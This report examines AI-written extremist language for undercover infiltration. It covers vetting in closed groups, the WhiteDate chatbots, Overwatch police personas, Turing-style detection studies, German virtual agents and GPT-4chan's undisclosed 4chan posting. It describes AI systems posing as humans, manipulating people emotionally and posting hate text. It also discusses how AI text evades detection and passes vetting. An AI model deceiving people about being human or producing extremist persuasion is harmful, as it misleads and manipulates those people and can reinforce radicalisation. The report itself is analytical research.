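# AI-written extremist language for undercover research and sock-puppet accounts

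## Who asks AI to write in an extremist voice, and what do they ask for?

Some extremist groups talk in closed forums and chats, where members vet newcomers. Reporters, academics and police join under false identities, and to stay in they sometimes have to write as a member would. AI models can now write these messages for them in seconds, in almost any style. Undercover work has always raised the question of how far an infiltrator may go in sounding like the people she watches, and now it also raises the question of what an AI system should write for her.

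Suppose the moderators of a far-right chat have just let in an undercover reporter, and one of them asks her to tell the group what she believes and how she came to believe it. She doesn't share the group's beliefs and has little idea how members express them, and a clumsy answer could end months of work. She tells an AI model that she is a journalist and asks for a reply of five or six sentences that the moderator will accept. Her purpose may be good, but the model can't check it, and she is asking for a statement of belief in the ideology she means to expose.

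### The people who ask

Covert research is research on people who do not know that anyone is studying them. Its mildest form is lurking, which means reading and recording a forum or chat without writing in it. In covert participation, the investigator writes there under a false identity. Either may require a sock-puppet account, an online account run under an invented identity to hide who is behind it. The biography the account presents is its cover story, which intelligence services call a legend. Abele (2020) relates in *Undercover with Extremists* that the extremism researcher Julia Ebner imagined hers "like a character in a novel".

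Reporters usually want to see how a group works from the inside. Alexander Nabert, then an editor at the German newspaper Welt am Sonntag, went undercover in neo-Nazi groups on the messaging app Telegram to learn how young people there became radical. According to *Death Weapons*, an account from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, he ran several false profiles, one of which took part in about 24 private groups and posted just enough to look active. The team had agreed beforehand to make the profiles convincing without posting racist or illegal material. It then analysed other people's messages, more than 98,000 of them from about 900 users. For their reporting on the Terrorgram Collective, an extremist group on Telegram, the American documentary series FRONTLINE and the newsroom ProPublica obtained a trove of chat logs and access to private channels where they could follow posts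 as they appeared.

Digital ethnographers study an online group as a community by joining it and observing it over a long time. They want to know what earns respect there, what gets a person expelled, and how newcomers change. Many of them could not post an AI-written message because most ethics approvals allow only lurking, as Mathieson (2024) notes in *User Journeys in Online Extremist Groups*. As a result, much of what outsiders know about private channels comes from journalists, activists and researchers acting as private citizens.

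Monitoring groups track who is recruiting, which narratives spread and whether anyone is planning violence. One of them, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) in London, tried to study extremist servers on the chat service Discord. Tuck, Guhl and colleagues (2023), in *Researching the Evolving Online Ecosystem*, report that the servers' entry questionnaires often demanded serious deception or the promotion of problematic beliefs, so the team stayed out of many of them. An AI model could have drafted the answers, but submitting them would still have meant deceiving people or promoting those beliefs.

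Auditors of recommendation algorithms need false accounts too, but they are studying the platform and have little reason to talk to anyone. Their accounts can show an interest in extreme content by liking, watching and searching, without writing any. *AutoLike* (2025) describes how auditors train sock puppets this way, and cites an earlier audit that used thousands of them to test whether YouTube recommended extreme ideological content. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 AI-controlled accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 US presidential election. The accounts could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on, but they published nothing of their own.

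Police want intelligence on suspects and, ultimately, evidence of crimes. Some US police departments near the Mexican border have paid for Overwatch, a product of the New York company Massive Blue. Overwatch's AI personas start conversations with suspected traffickers, "radicalized" activists and student protesters. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reported this using public records and found no known arrests from the product as of summer 2024.

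### Why closed groups test newcomers' language

Members of extremist groups vet newcomers with questions and checks because any of them may be an informer. David and Risius explain in *Between Suspicion and Selection* how vetting changed when groups moved online. Offline, a group can tell a recruit to commit a crime, which proves loyalty and makes it harder to leave. Such tests are difficult to set on an anonymous forum, so members have to judge newcomers mostly by what they write.

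David and Risius compared two forums that treat newcomers very differently. On the first, a forum for incels (men who build an identity, and often a violently misogynistic ideology, around their failure to find a partner), established members greet newcomers with abuse, and each account is visibly marked as a novice's until it has made 500 posts. Members defend the abuse as protection against infiltrators. It also drives off sincere incels, which the forum can tolerate because it has no clear political goal and no great need of recruits. The second, a white-supremacist forum, wants recruits. Newcomers introduce themselves in a special section, say why they have come, and are told that they must read a great deal. If members approve of a newcomer's motives and ancestry, they welcome him or her warmly.

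Other groups vet new members more formally. Fascist Forge, a forum that opened in 2018, made applicants take a membership exam, according to the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2019). Mathieson, who held focus groups with experts who had been inside private extremist channels, lists invitations, questionnaires, online interviews, demands for evidence or action, meetings in person and even DNA tests. Far-right groups tend to want verifiable personal details along with a statement of ideology. Islamist communities also want to spread their message, and verify members mainly in channels used for planning. Fluent text helps with a questionnaire, but it helps little at a meeting in person and not at all with a DNA test.

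When members test someone by their words, they look for in-group language: the vocabulary, jokes, tone and coded phrases by which they recognise one another. For *IYKYK* (2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts from an incel forum and the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. They asked sociologists whether someone's use of each candidate word in a neutral setting would make them more inclined to think that person belonged to the group. The sociologists said yes to 1,401 words from the incel forum and 399 from Stormfront. Some of this language hides meaning from outsiders, and some only shows that the writer belongs. It also changes fast. The paper quotes Ksenija Bogetić's remark that incel vocabulary develops at a rate that "almost escapes linguistic description". A reporter who has learned last year's words may give herself away, and text from an AI model whose training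 data stop at last year may be outdated in the same way.

She could stay silent, which may be quite safe in a big channel. ISD found a supposedly private German-language channel with 12,049 subscribers, too many for anyone to question them all. But Mathieson's experts said that talk of attacks and events usually takes place in smaller groups with heavier vetting, where a silent member is easier to notice. On the incel forum, an account that never posts keeps its novice mark. Nabert compromised by posting a few times, which suggests that staying in a group can take little writing.

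### Six kinds of request

"Writing in an extremist voice" means producing text as if a sincere member of an extremist movement had written it. Much of what investigators might ask of an AI model doesn't go that far, and treating all their requests alike makes the subject harder than it is. The scale below, devised for this report, orders requests by how much of the movement's message the model would have to supply.

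| Kind | What the asker wants | One such request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decoding | An explanation of what members write | An analyst pastes in a post full of unfamiliar abbreviations and asks what it means. |
| 2. Advice on conduct | Guidance on behaviour, with no text to post | An ethnographer asks whether to answer a hostile message or let it pass. |
| 3. Biography and small talk | An invented life and everyday chat, without ideology | A reporter asks for a job, a home town and some remarks about the weekend's football. |
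| 4. Signals of membership | Brief agreement, or answers to vetting | A monitoring researcher asks for an acceptable reply to a server's entry question about his politics. |
| 5. Original ideological posts | Argument or commentary in an extremist voice | A reporter asks for three paragraphs on a news event as a committed member would see it. |
| 6. Recruitment or incitement | Text that draws people in or moves them to act | An infiltrator who has won the moderators' trust asks for an appeal to teenagers to join, or for a call to violence. |

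Decoding in-group terms is the request with the best evidence behind it. De Kock and colleagues tested Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. It defined 44.7% of incel terms correctly when given only the term and an explanation of what in-group language is. With fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term, the figure rose to 90.3%. It reached 73.5% for terms from Stormfront, whose members rely more on acronyms and symbols. Newer models may well do better. The researchers also note that developers remove toxic text from training data so that models will not produce it, but this can make models worse at understanding it. They suggest separate models for generating text and for monitoring extremism.

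A persona built for infiltration can have a biography free of ideology. Raw Story's *Cops deploy undercover AI bots to infiltrate college protests* relays that one of Massive Blue's "protest" personas was a lonely, divorced woman of 36 without children who liked baking, activism and "body positivity". Her profile would be unremarkable on any dating site. Whether police should use such a persona to talk to students is a serious question, but the answer does not depend on how the profile is worded.

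Signals of membership and original posts are harder to separate, and the reporter from the opening is a borderline case. The moderator has asked what she believes and why, and five or six sentences of reasons are already a small ideological essay. A signal would be enough if he wanted only a yes or no. On the white-supremacist forum that David and Risius studied, newcomers' introductions are threads that other members read and answer, so a vetting answer can have an audience well beyond the person who asked for it.

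An AI model can draft a single biography, signal, ideological post or recruitment appeal for a person to read and then post or discard, or a chatbot can write such messages continuously and send them itself. Overwatch is built to work the second way, as were the chatbots that an infiltrator used on WhiteDate, a dating site for white supremacists. In the neighbouring field of cybercrime, *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (Bossi, Saccani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of eleven AI agents that posed as an ordinary user in 104 live forum conversations, with a software filter to check its messages before they went out. A reporter who reads each draft before posting it can still decide that a sentence goes too far, but when a chatbot sends its own messages, that decision depends largely on rules its builders wrote in advance.

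### The same text as disguise and as message

For the person who asks, the text is a disguise. She does not mean it, her editor knows that she does not mean it, and she may think of it much as an actor thinks of a villain's lines. The people in the chat have no access to any of this. They meet a message from a fellow member, and it works on them, if it works at all, as a sincere one would. (Philosophers distinguish between using words and merely mentioning them, as in quotation; a sock-puppet account cannot put its posts in quotation marks.)

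How much a few such messages matter is debatable. Schwertberger (2026) studied 155 German-speaking far-right Telegram groups in *Group Dynamics in Far-Right Telegram Communities* and concluded that members come for validation and recognition as well as ideology, and that everyday exchanges keep them attached. On that view, a short "I agree" from a false account gives a real member some of the validation he came for. *Making space for hate* (2023), by the British anti-extremism organisation HOPE not hate, looked at the Telegram users most likely to push others towards more extreme ideas. Some were what it calls reinforcers, who largely repeat narratives already in circulation, so a user can be influential without being original. But reinforcers are prominent and post in high volume. A reporter who writes twice a month is neither prominent nor prolific, though a chatbot could be both.

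Longer texts carry a more obvious risk. On the incel forum, one newcomer compiled supposed scientific proof of the group's beliefs, and his post ended up in the must-read section. Nothing suggests that he was an infiltrator, but if he had been, later newcomers would still have found his post there. Some of those readers may be very young. Nabert's team identified members of one neo-Nazi chat group who had reportedly joined at 13 and 11.

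## Has AI been used to infiltrate extremist groups, and does it pass as a member?

At least one investigator has placed AI chatbots among white supremacists under false identities, and she reports that real members believed the chatbots were fellow members. American police have bought AI personas for similar work but have achieved little with them. Neither case includes measurements of how well the AI passed, so that evidence has to come from experiments on ordinary social media and in ordinary conversation. In those experiments, models can fool the people who talk to them, but software trained on thousands of examples usually detects AI text.

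### The chatbots on WhiteDate

WhiteDate opened in 2017 as a dating site for white people only. The Barbed Wire (2026), a Texas news outlet, went through some 300 profiles from the state and found that the site had asked users for their IQ and let them say they wanted more than four children. The site also offered "White Genocide" as one of its "mindsets". Some users called themselves National Socialists. Others gave no political label, and one man in Dallas wrote that he wasn't really into politics.

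In 2025 an anti-fascist activist who goes by Martha Root put chatbots on WhiteDate, a white supremacist dating site. The chatbots posed as single women and drew men into long, amorous chats while she downloaded the site's data, according to The Daily Beast's *White Supremacist Dating Site Hacked by AI Catfishers*. She worked with two German journalists, the freelancer Eva Hoffmann and Christian Fuchs of the weekly Die Zeit, which published an article on WhiteDate that October. On 29 December the three presented the results at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hackers' conference in Hamburg.

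Their summary of the talk, *The Heartbreak Machine* (2025), in the Chaos Communication Congress programme claims that the bots passed the site's verification checks and even earned "white verified" status. It also claims that some users became attached to the bots and some fell in love. Tangermann adds in *Woman Hacks “Tinder for Nazis”* that one user, unprompted, invited a bot's account to a meet-up of members in northern Germany. Root watched the group from a distance, since a chatbot couldn't attend.

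All of this comes from Root and the journalists who worked with her. Later retellings add little evidence because they mostly repeat the talk or one another. For example, a web page of the German Missions in Canada praises the chatbot in almost the same words that Tangermann used. The invitation is the best-supported claim, since it led to an event that Root then saw take place. The badge is harder to interpret because it is unclear from the summary what a user had to do to become "white verified". If a moderator merely glanced at a photograph, the badge would not be evidence of how the bots wrote.

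Some men reportedly fell in love with the bots, but no one outside the project appears to have counted how many conversations the bots held, how many men lost interest, or how many told the "woman" that she was a machine. Without those counts, the bots may have fooled nearly everyone, or only a handful of men among hundreds who were indifferent. The data that Root took may make a count possible, because they include internal communications, as Hackread reports in *Researcher Wipes White Supremacist Dating Sites, Leaks Data on okstupid.lol*. If those include private messages, someone with access could compare how long men kept writing to the bots and to real women.

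The accounts also disagree on basic facts. Tangermann puts the membership at more than 6,500, and Hackread puts it at over 8,000. Hackread reports that the data collection also covered two other far-right sites, which might explain part of the gap. Tangermann names the model as Meta's Llama, while unsigned notes on the talk, also headed *The Heartbreak Machine*, name Vicuna. Both could be right, because Vicuna is an adapted version of an early Llama. Either way, the model was open-weight, so a company's rules against bots posing as humans are hard to enforce on it. If the bots did as well as Root says, they did so with a model that was not among the most capable of its day.

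### The leak and the deletion

Much of the news coverage conflated the chatbots with the leak of members' data and the deletion of the site, neither of which involved AI. Root showed on stage that WhiteDate had left its complete user list at an address anyone could open, so she needed no false identity to download it. Hackread describes about 100 gigabytes of material, including photographs that still carried the coordinates of where they were taken. Root put part of it on a satirical website with a map. The rest went to Distributed Denial of Secrets, an organisation that archives leaked data and restricts this collection to verified journalists and researchers.

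At the end of the talk, dressed as a Pink Power Ranger, she ran a program that announced the deletion of WhiteDate and two sister sites, one for sperm and egg donors and one for freelance work. The sites did go offline. Tangermann treats the deletion as real, backups included, while The Barbed Wire more cautiously calls it a theatrical symbol of the sites' removal.

The bots seem to have played a modest part in unmasking the site's founder, a former pianist from Kiel, by supplying a lead through a chatbot's conversation. According to the unsigned notes, Root followed the people at the meet-up to a villa near the city, but the decisive clue came from routine research into the public trademark registration for the site's name.

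Germany's domestic intelligence service had earlier mistaken another woman for the founder. According to heise's *Fatal click at BfV*, which draws on Die Zeit, the service's investigators found a Berlin university employee whose real name matched the founder's pseudonym and reported that they had clearly identified her as the founder. The university dismissed her in July 2024. That October, the Berlin authorities admitted they were now certain someone else had been using the name, but the university had already filled her job.

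The leaked profiles can lead to the same kind of mistake. One Houston man told The Barbed Wire that he had never heard of the site and had lost access to the email address years before, though the reporters found signs of more recent use. A British councillor, whose party suspended her after the leak, said that she had visited while researching modern paganism and had called herself "pro-white" only so that members would trust her. If she is telling the truth, that description was enough to get her in. But she may be using undercover research as an excuse, and her profile would look the same either way.

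### A persona written by hand

Some years before Root, a Jewish reporter joined WhiteDate without AI, as she describes in The Nation's *Going Undercover on a Racist Dating Site*. She invented "Ashlynn", a blonde gun owner from rural Iowa, and gave her a username built from two well-known neo-Nazi number codes. The pictures came from the social-media account of a real European woman who liked hunting. After the Berlin case, it's easy to imagine what could happen to that woman if someone recognised her. Dozens of men wrote to Ashlynn.

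The reporter wanted to hear from ordinary men because the movement's spokesmen know how to sound moderate for the press. A lot of what the men sent her was banal. They wrote about their cats, video games and the price of petrol, but also about guns and the white children they hoped to have. She got her best material by asking what they would write in a love letter to their future white wife. The replies mixed courtship with plans for a racially pure state, and she got them without writing any ideology herself.

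She did go further at least once, when Ashlynn used a slur for Jews. One suitor told her that this had made her the most beautiful woman in the world. His reply shows how a closed group draws an infiltrator in by responding most warmly to the worst thing she has written. A reporter can notice that and stop, but a chatbot designed to keep a man talking would tend to write more of whatever pleased him, unless someone had told it not to.

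AI mostly reduced the labour involved. One woman can answer only so many men before she tires, whereas chatbots can answer at any hour, and Root's ran for months. The method hardly changed, since Ashlynn and the bots both relied on lonely men on a site with few women.

Supervision may have changed more. The Nation's reporter wrote each of Ashlynn's messages and can account for all of them. Neither the Chaos Communication Congress summary nor Tangermann's article states how many of the bots' messages Root read before they were sent, or whether any of them praised or intensified a man's racism. In a private chat, no third person would see such a message. Long automated conversations also produce a lot of text to read, and software apparently did some of that reading, since the summary mentions "automated conversational analysis". The reporter came to see the men as people, which she found made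 their choices more abhorrent, and reading a database probably wouldn't give anyone the same sense of them.

### AI personas for the police

Massive Blue sells American police departments a product called Overwatch, which works on a similar principle with different targets. Company marketing obtained by 404 Media promises "lifelike virtual agents" that infiltrate and engage with criminal networks. The personas include the lonely protester who likes baking. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* describes two others, a shy 14-year-old boy of Ecuadorian descent and a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen and who writes the appropriate dialect of Arabic.

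It is unclear whether anyone has believed in these personas. Little is known even about Pinal County, Arizona, the best-documented customer. When Kevin Cavanaugh, then an elected county supervisor, asked what the program did, the chief deputy told him that the details were essentially trade secrets. According to Criminal Legal News, after six months and nearly half a million dollars, the sheriff had made no arrests with the program, though his office was following a lead in an arson case. Massive Blue declined to say how many arrests its product had contributed to anywhere.

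The personas may have worked despite the lack of arrests, since six months is short for an undercover investigation and police may have gathered intelligence that never reached a court. But it's also possible that nobody answered them, and the secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing which happened. Criminal Legal News adds that no one outside knows whether the system keeps tamper-proof logs of what its personas write. A suspect's lawyer would need those logs to show that a persona had encouraged him.

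Even success with protesters and activists would be weak evidence that AI could pass in closed extremist groups, because protesters and activists often talk willingly to strangers to gain support. Getting a reply from a student organiser is much easier than passing an interview with a neo-Nazi moderator.

### How well models imitate online communities

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, measured imitation more carefully than anyone in these cases. In a classic Turing test, a person converses with an unseen partner and guesses whether it's a human or a machine. Pagan and colleagues used software to make the guess, arguing that people routinely miss small differences in wording and emotional tone.

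The researchers collected twenty real replies from each of 250 X users, 492 users of Reddit's main politics forum, and 59 clusters of similar accounts on Bluesky. AI models then wrote one-sentence replies to the same messages, imitating the user who had replied. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on equal numbers of human and AI replies and tested it on replies it hadn't seen. If the imitations were perfect, the classifier could only guess and would be right 50% of the time.

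No model came close to that. The researchers tested nine open-weight models from six families (Apertus, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen). When a model had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time on every platform. More elaborate methods lowered that to between 70% and 80%. Imitations of X users were the hardest to spot. A much larger version of Llama did no better than the small ones.

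Describing to a model the person it was supposed to imitate made its text no harder to detect, and sometimes easier. Models did improve when they were given samples of that person's real writing. A detailed invented biography therefore probably does little to make a fake member sound real.

Tone was the most persistent sign that a model had written a text. Pagan and colleagues found that toxicity, meaning how insulting or hostile a text is, was among the features that best distinguished AI-written from human-written text for almost every model on all three platforms. Better methods largely fixed the models' use of hashtags and emojis but not their toxicity, which became a relatively stronger sign on X and Reddit. Emotional vocabulary also differed, in words for affection and optimism and, on Reddit, in words for aggression and power.

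The most likely explanation is that developers train chat models to be pleasant. This fits another result, that models not yet trained to follow instructions passed better than those that had been. If so, the gap should widen on a forum where members routinely insult outsiders and abuse newcomers. That is an extrapolation, because Pagan and colleagues tested only mainstream platforms. The prediction also wouldn't hold for a model trained on hateful posts, such as GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained in 2022.

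The study also turned up a trade-off that an infiltrator would feel. The harder a reply was to detect, the less it tended to resemble in meaning what the real user had written. On Reddit, the typical similarity score fell from 0.25 to 0.20, where 1 would mean the same content. When the researchers had a model write twenty candidate replies and picked out both the most human-sounding one and the one closest in meaning to the original, the two choices coincided only 5% to 10% of the time, and pure chance would give 5%. Sounding like a person on the internet and saying what this person would say here are apparently separate skills. (The scores need some caution. Two sincere members of a forum might also answer the same post quite differently.)

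The detector is right three times out of four, but it judged single sentences, and an account that stays for months leaves hundreds of them. If the detector's mistakes were independent, a majority verdict over eleven messages would be right about 97% of the time. Real mistakes wouldn't be independent, since one persona tends to fool the detector or fail in the same way each time, but evidence still accumulates across messages. However, few moderators have a detector trained on their own members' posts, or thousands of labelled AI imitations to train it with. The accuracy figures therefore apply to a well-equipped opponent and don't measure what a suspicious man reading a chat on his phone would notice.

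A newer study of human judges points the other way. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a Turing test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to do worse than models had done in American English, because Finnish makes up far less of the training data, but it passed. Many participants went wrong because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Segersven and Henttonen suggest that a Turing test is best understood as a check on whether an AI system can show "credible membership in a particular social world", which is very close to the purpose of vetting.

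The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Pagan and colleagues used mostly small models, all of them now old, and a judge trained in advance on the differences. The Finnish participants faced a more capable model and had only their own sense of the language to go by. Together, the results suggest that slang is a weak defence when people do the judging. But colloquial Finnish is widely available on the public internet, unlike the talk of a private chat with forty members, and developers filter out much of the hateful text that they do collect.

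Understanding such talk is easier than using it as a member would, and Llama 3.3 understood most incel terms in tests by de Kock and colleagues. Besides knowing what terms mean, a member has to sense when a joke has gone stale or a word has begun to mark its user as an outsider. New terms keep appearing, and researchers are still working out how to find them. The first issue of Digital Hate Review, a journal that began publishing in September 2026, covers the discovery of emerging hate terminology among other subjects.

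### Why a militant chat would be harder

The men on WhiteDate wanted to believe they were talking to real women. By Tangermann's figures, 86% of users were male, or about six men for every woman, and the site urged men to hand out flyers to women they met. A man who ignored a real woman lost a rare chance, whereas believing a bot only wasted some of his evenings. Members of a chat about weapons or attacks have more reason to be suspicious, because one informer can send them all to prison, while turning away a sincere applicant loses them only one recruit. A message that charmed a lonely man on WhiteDate could get a newcomer expelled from such a chat.

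Dating sites also suit chat models because courtship calls for warmth, patience and questions about the other person, the register in which these models are strongest. A bot that manages only small talk might still meet people who matter to an investigation, since extremists use dating platforms to recruit as well as to find partners, as White (2021) notes in *One-Stop-Shop for Recruitment and Dating*. But someone who wrote in the manner of a dating profile on Iron March, the neo-Nazi forum that ran from 2011 to 2017, would probably have drawn attention at once. The forum's slogan combined an antisemitic slur with a call for race war, as Keen (2019) recalls in *From Iron March to Fascist Forge*, and models seem to do worst at that kind of hostility.

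Each of Root's bots also had to convince only one man at a time, and a man who grew suspicious had no obvious way to check with the others. In a group chat, dozens of people read every message and can scroll back to what a newcomer claimed months earlier. One of them may come from the town where she says she grew up. If a chatbot contradicts itself, any member who is paying attention could notice.

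Text also stops being enough sooner in extremist groups than on dating sites. When the invitation to the meet-up came, the bot could do no more, and a person had to decide what to do next. Someone on a dating site can put off meeting for weeks without seeming odd, but the groups Mathieson's experts described hold interviews, meet in person and demand action, which leaves less room for excuses.

None of this proves that a bot would fail. Many extremist channels admit anyone without vetting. Where a group does vet applicants, a person can handle the parts a model does badly, such as choosing among its drafts or taking a phone call, but then the person and the model have passed together. Researchers could test the model's contribution fairly directly, without deceiving a live group, by mixing real vetting answers with AI-written ones and asking former members which applicants they would have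 admitted. The study would produce a set of vetting answers shown to work, which the researchers could hardly publish.

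## What happens when infiltrators post extremist content themselves?

Infiltrators who have posted as believers report that real believers found their posts encouraging. Some infiltrators have also changed what a group did, and their posts end up in the data that other people use to study extremism. There is much less evidence that such posts have won over outsiders or led to violence. The largest current example is in Germany, where intelligence officers pose as extremists online, but the authorities keep secret almost everything those officers write.

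### Germany's virtual agents

Germany's federal domestic intelligence service and its sixteen state counterparts watch people and groups they suspect of working against the democratic constitution. Since 2019 they have invested heavily in what they call virtual agents, officers who run sock-puppet accounts in extremist channels. Some of the people involved described the work in a September 2022 article in the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung.

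One agent said she had joined the service out of idealism, to act against right-wing extremists. She explained that sharing or liking what other people wrote wasn't enough to make her credible, so she had to make statements of her own. She knew that this reinforced people's worldview, but she considered it her job to "feed" the scene. According to the article, officers may spread propaganda and sometimes commit offences such as incitement to hatred. The head of one state service called the method the future of intelligence gathering.

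Her remarks have mostly circulated second hand, and the numbers have changed in the retelling. WSWS's *German secret service operates hundreds of far-right social media profiles* (2022), on a socialist news site, puts the federal service's strength at 100 or more agents, each with up to five or six identities, which could mean 500 or 600 accounts. Brussels Signal's *German intelligence agents run hundreds of dubious fake accounts on social media* (2025) cites the same newspaper for a figure of "over a hundred" accounts for the federal and state services combined.

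In response to the article, members of the federal parliament from Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, asked the government how many accounts there were, how many criminal posts the agents had published, and whether official statistics on online hate crime included those posts. The government replied on 25 October 2022 in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Berichte über Fake-Accounts des Bundesamtes für Verfassungsschutz auf Social Media* (2022). It refused to give any figures, even in a classified document that members could have read in a secure room. It argued that extremists might work out the service's methods and change how they communicated, and that even a slight risk of this was too great.

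The AfD also asked whether the accounts distorted the picture of extremism online, and whether goading extremists could affect the wider social climate. The government answered that it designs covert operations so that these dangers do not exist, but did not explain how.

The agent and the government may both be right, since she was talking about the people in her channels, while the government was talking about statistics and society. But she described encouragement as an unavoidable part of the job, which is hard to reconcile with a design that removes all the danger. She had little reason to invent an admission that reflects badly on her. However, she could see only how people replied to her, and they might have held the same beliefs just as firmly without her.

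### Who asked, and why it matters

The AfD, which asked many of the parliamentary questions on this subject, is itself under observation. By December 2025, the intelligence services of Thuringia, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg had classed its branches there as confirmed right-wing extremist (Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, *Aktuelle Entwicklungen in der parlamentarischen Rechtsprechung*, 2025), and the party was fighting its federal classification in court. In 2024, the Munich Administrative Court ruled that Bavaria's intelligence service may observe the whole party and may in principle use intelligence methods to do so (VG München, *Erfolglose Klage des bayerischen Landesverbands der Partei "Alternative für Deutschland"*, 2024).

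The party therefore has two interests in the answers. It could learn something about the surveillance of its own members, and it gains politically if voters believe that the state writes the extremism it warns about. Neither interest makes the questions bad, and other parties have asked similar ones. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Einsatz, Verwendung und Überwachung von Accounts in Kommunikationsnetzwerken durch Bundesbehörden* (2024), the left-wing party Die Linke asked about federal agencies' accounts. The Bremer Senat's *Aliasidentitäten des Landesamtes für Verfassungsschutz Bremen in sozialen Medien* (2025) records questions to the government of Bremen from the small party Bündnis Deutschland.

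Two state constitutional courts have since found that governments withheld too much. In the first case, the Thuringian government had declined to give numbers in the Thüringer Landtag's *Angebliche Nutzung von Fake-Accounts in Chatgruppen* (2023). On 20 November 2024, the Thuringian constitutional court announced its ruling that parts of this refusal had violated the rights of the AfD members who asked. The court reasoned that the total number of accounts doesn't reveal which groups the officers are in or whom they are watching.

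The members won little in practice. An election had ended the parliament's term and, with it, the government's duty to answer, so the government saw no need to correct its old reply. In the Thüringer Landtag's *Digitale Agenten und Fake-Accounts in sozialen Netzwerken* (2025), it promised to answer in line with the ruling if asked again.

### What the state governments have disclosed

Berlin gave its figures within weeks of the ruling. In the Abgeordnetenhaus Berlin's *Fake-Accounts beim Verfassungsschutz Berlin?* (2024), the city's government reported 236 accounts and 70 staff who worked on them among other duties. A year and a half later, in *Fake-Accounts beim Verfassungsschutz Berlin im Jahr 2026* (2026), it reported 413 accounts and about the same number of staff. Instagram accounts had risen from 37 to 83 and TikTok accounts from 15 to 37. In both years the service used more of its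 accounts on right-wing extremism than on any other field. Brussels Signal also relays a count of 287 accounts for Brandenburg, while Saxony would say only that its total was in the low hundreds.

Other states disclosed less. Baden-Württemberg gave no figure in July 2025 and pointed out that a Thuringian ruling does not bind it (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Nutzung von Fake-Accounts in Chatgruppen durch das Landesamt für Verfassungsschutz Baden-Württemberg*, 2025). Lower Saxony refused the same month, arguing that members of parliament were asking the same questions almost everywhere and that someone could piece the answers together (Niedersächsischer Landtag, *Fake-Accounts des Verfassungsschutzes Niedersachsen?*, 2025). Bavaria said it keeps no statistics on which employee uses which account (Bayerischer Landtag, *Fake-Accounts und Fake-Identitäten des bayerischen Verfassungsschutzes*,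 2025).

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. On a platform with a few hundred users, even a small number could help members find the officer among them, so Berlin names only the larger platforms. An officer who has been identified could be in real danger if they later have to meet the group in person.

The published totals also give very little information about posting. Berlin's list includes accounts on Spotify, Zoom and the business network Xing, which seem poorly suited to spreading propaganda. Baden-Württemberg separates false identities created for an operation from profiles that officers use only to read, but other states may count both. Berlin now has nearly six accounts for each employee involved, up from just over three. If employees posted from every account as often as a committed member does, they would have time for little else, so they probably use many of the accounts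 mostly to read.

Bavaria said most plainly that its officers may communicate actively under a false identity for a particular purpose, but may not found or steer an extremist movement. They must also document each case, partly so that the state's data protection commissioner can check their work. Baden-Württemberg has the same ban on founding and steering, and reported that its service had created no online groups since 2015. Berlin said it had created none either.

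In Lower Saxony, undercover officers may not commit any criminal offence. When the AfD asked how many offences they had committed, the government cited this rule in reply. That doesn't show that nobody has broken the rule, though it may well be effective. The reply is also in tension with the Süddeutsche Zeitung's report that officers sometimes commit such offences, although the federal service works under a different law.

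In June 2026, an AfD member asked Berlin's government to what extent officers post, comment or send messages, and how the service makes sure they don't provoke anyone into crime or extremism. The government answered that supervisors ensure this, and kept the rest of its answer secret.

The second constitutional ruling came two weeks later, in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. The state's government had told a member of parliament the maximum number of accounts in confidence, but had refused to publish it or to say how many online groups its service had created or run. In the Landesverfassungsgericht Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's *Urteil vom 09. Juli 2026* (2026), the judges held that the government should have published the number of accounts and answered the question about groups. They also thought it unrealistic to expect officers to take in information without at least occasionally joining the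 conversation. The judges had no posts to examine, so this was a judgement about how people behave, but it agrees with what the agent said four years earlier.

None of these governments included an example of a post in its answers, so outsiders can't tell whether a virtual agent typically writes simple greetings to other members or a page of racial theory.

### GPT-4chan

The German agents write too little in public view for outsiders to study. GPT-4chan wrote much more in public. In 2022 its maker, Yannic Kilcher, further trained GPT-J, an open-weight model, on more than three years of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum. The posts came from its "Politically Incorrect" board, where racism and antisemitism are routine. He then connected the model to the board and let it post without telling anyone there.

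Kilcher's bots wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, which he estimated was more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day. They wrote about 30,000 in all. No human infiltrator could post at nearly this rate, and the reporter from the first section wrote only two posts a month.

Users became suspicious, mainly because of the bots' posting patterns rather than their language. The board shows a country flag on each post, and Kilcher had routed his bots through the Seychelles. Regulars noticed that someone from a tiny island state seemed to be posting around the clock. Some guessed that it was a bot, while others suspected a team of people or a government operation. The bots also left many empty replies, which would be strange for a person to do repeatedly. After Kilcher switched the bots off, users kept accusing one another of being bots.

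This suggests that a model trained on hateful posts may avoid the tone that gave away the ordinary chat models Pagan and colleagues studied. GPT-4chan sounded right to many readers, though its behaviour revealed that it was a bot. But the board doesn't vet users and hardly anyone there has a lasting identity, so the bots never had to maintain a consistent backstory.

Hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement, organised by Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich, condemning Kilcher's deployment of the model. They accepted that there can be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as detecting or understanding it, but objected that Kilcher had released the model's output among people who did not know that a machine was writing. Kilcher had also made the model available to download until the hosting platform, Hugging Face, blocked access to it.

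Kilcher replied that his critics could not name anyone the bots had harmed. He argued that the board was already full of such posts and that a bot writing in the same style barely changed what it was like to be there. He regarded the episode as a prank.

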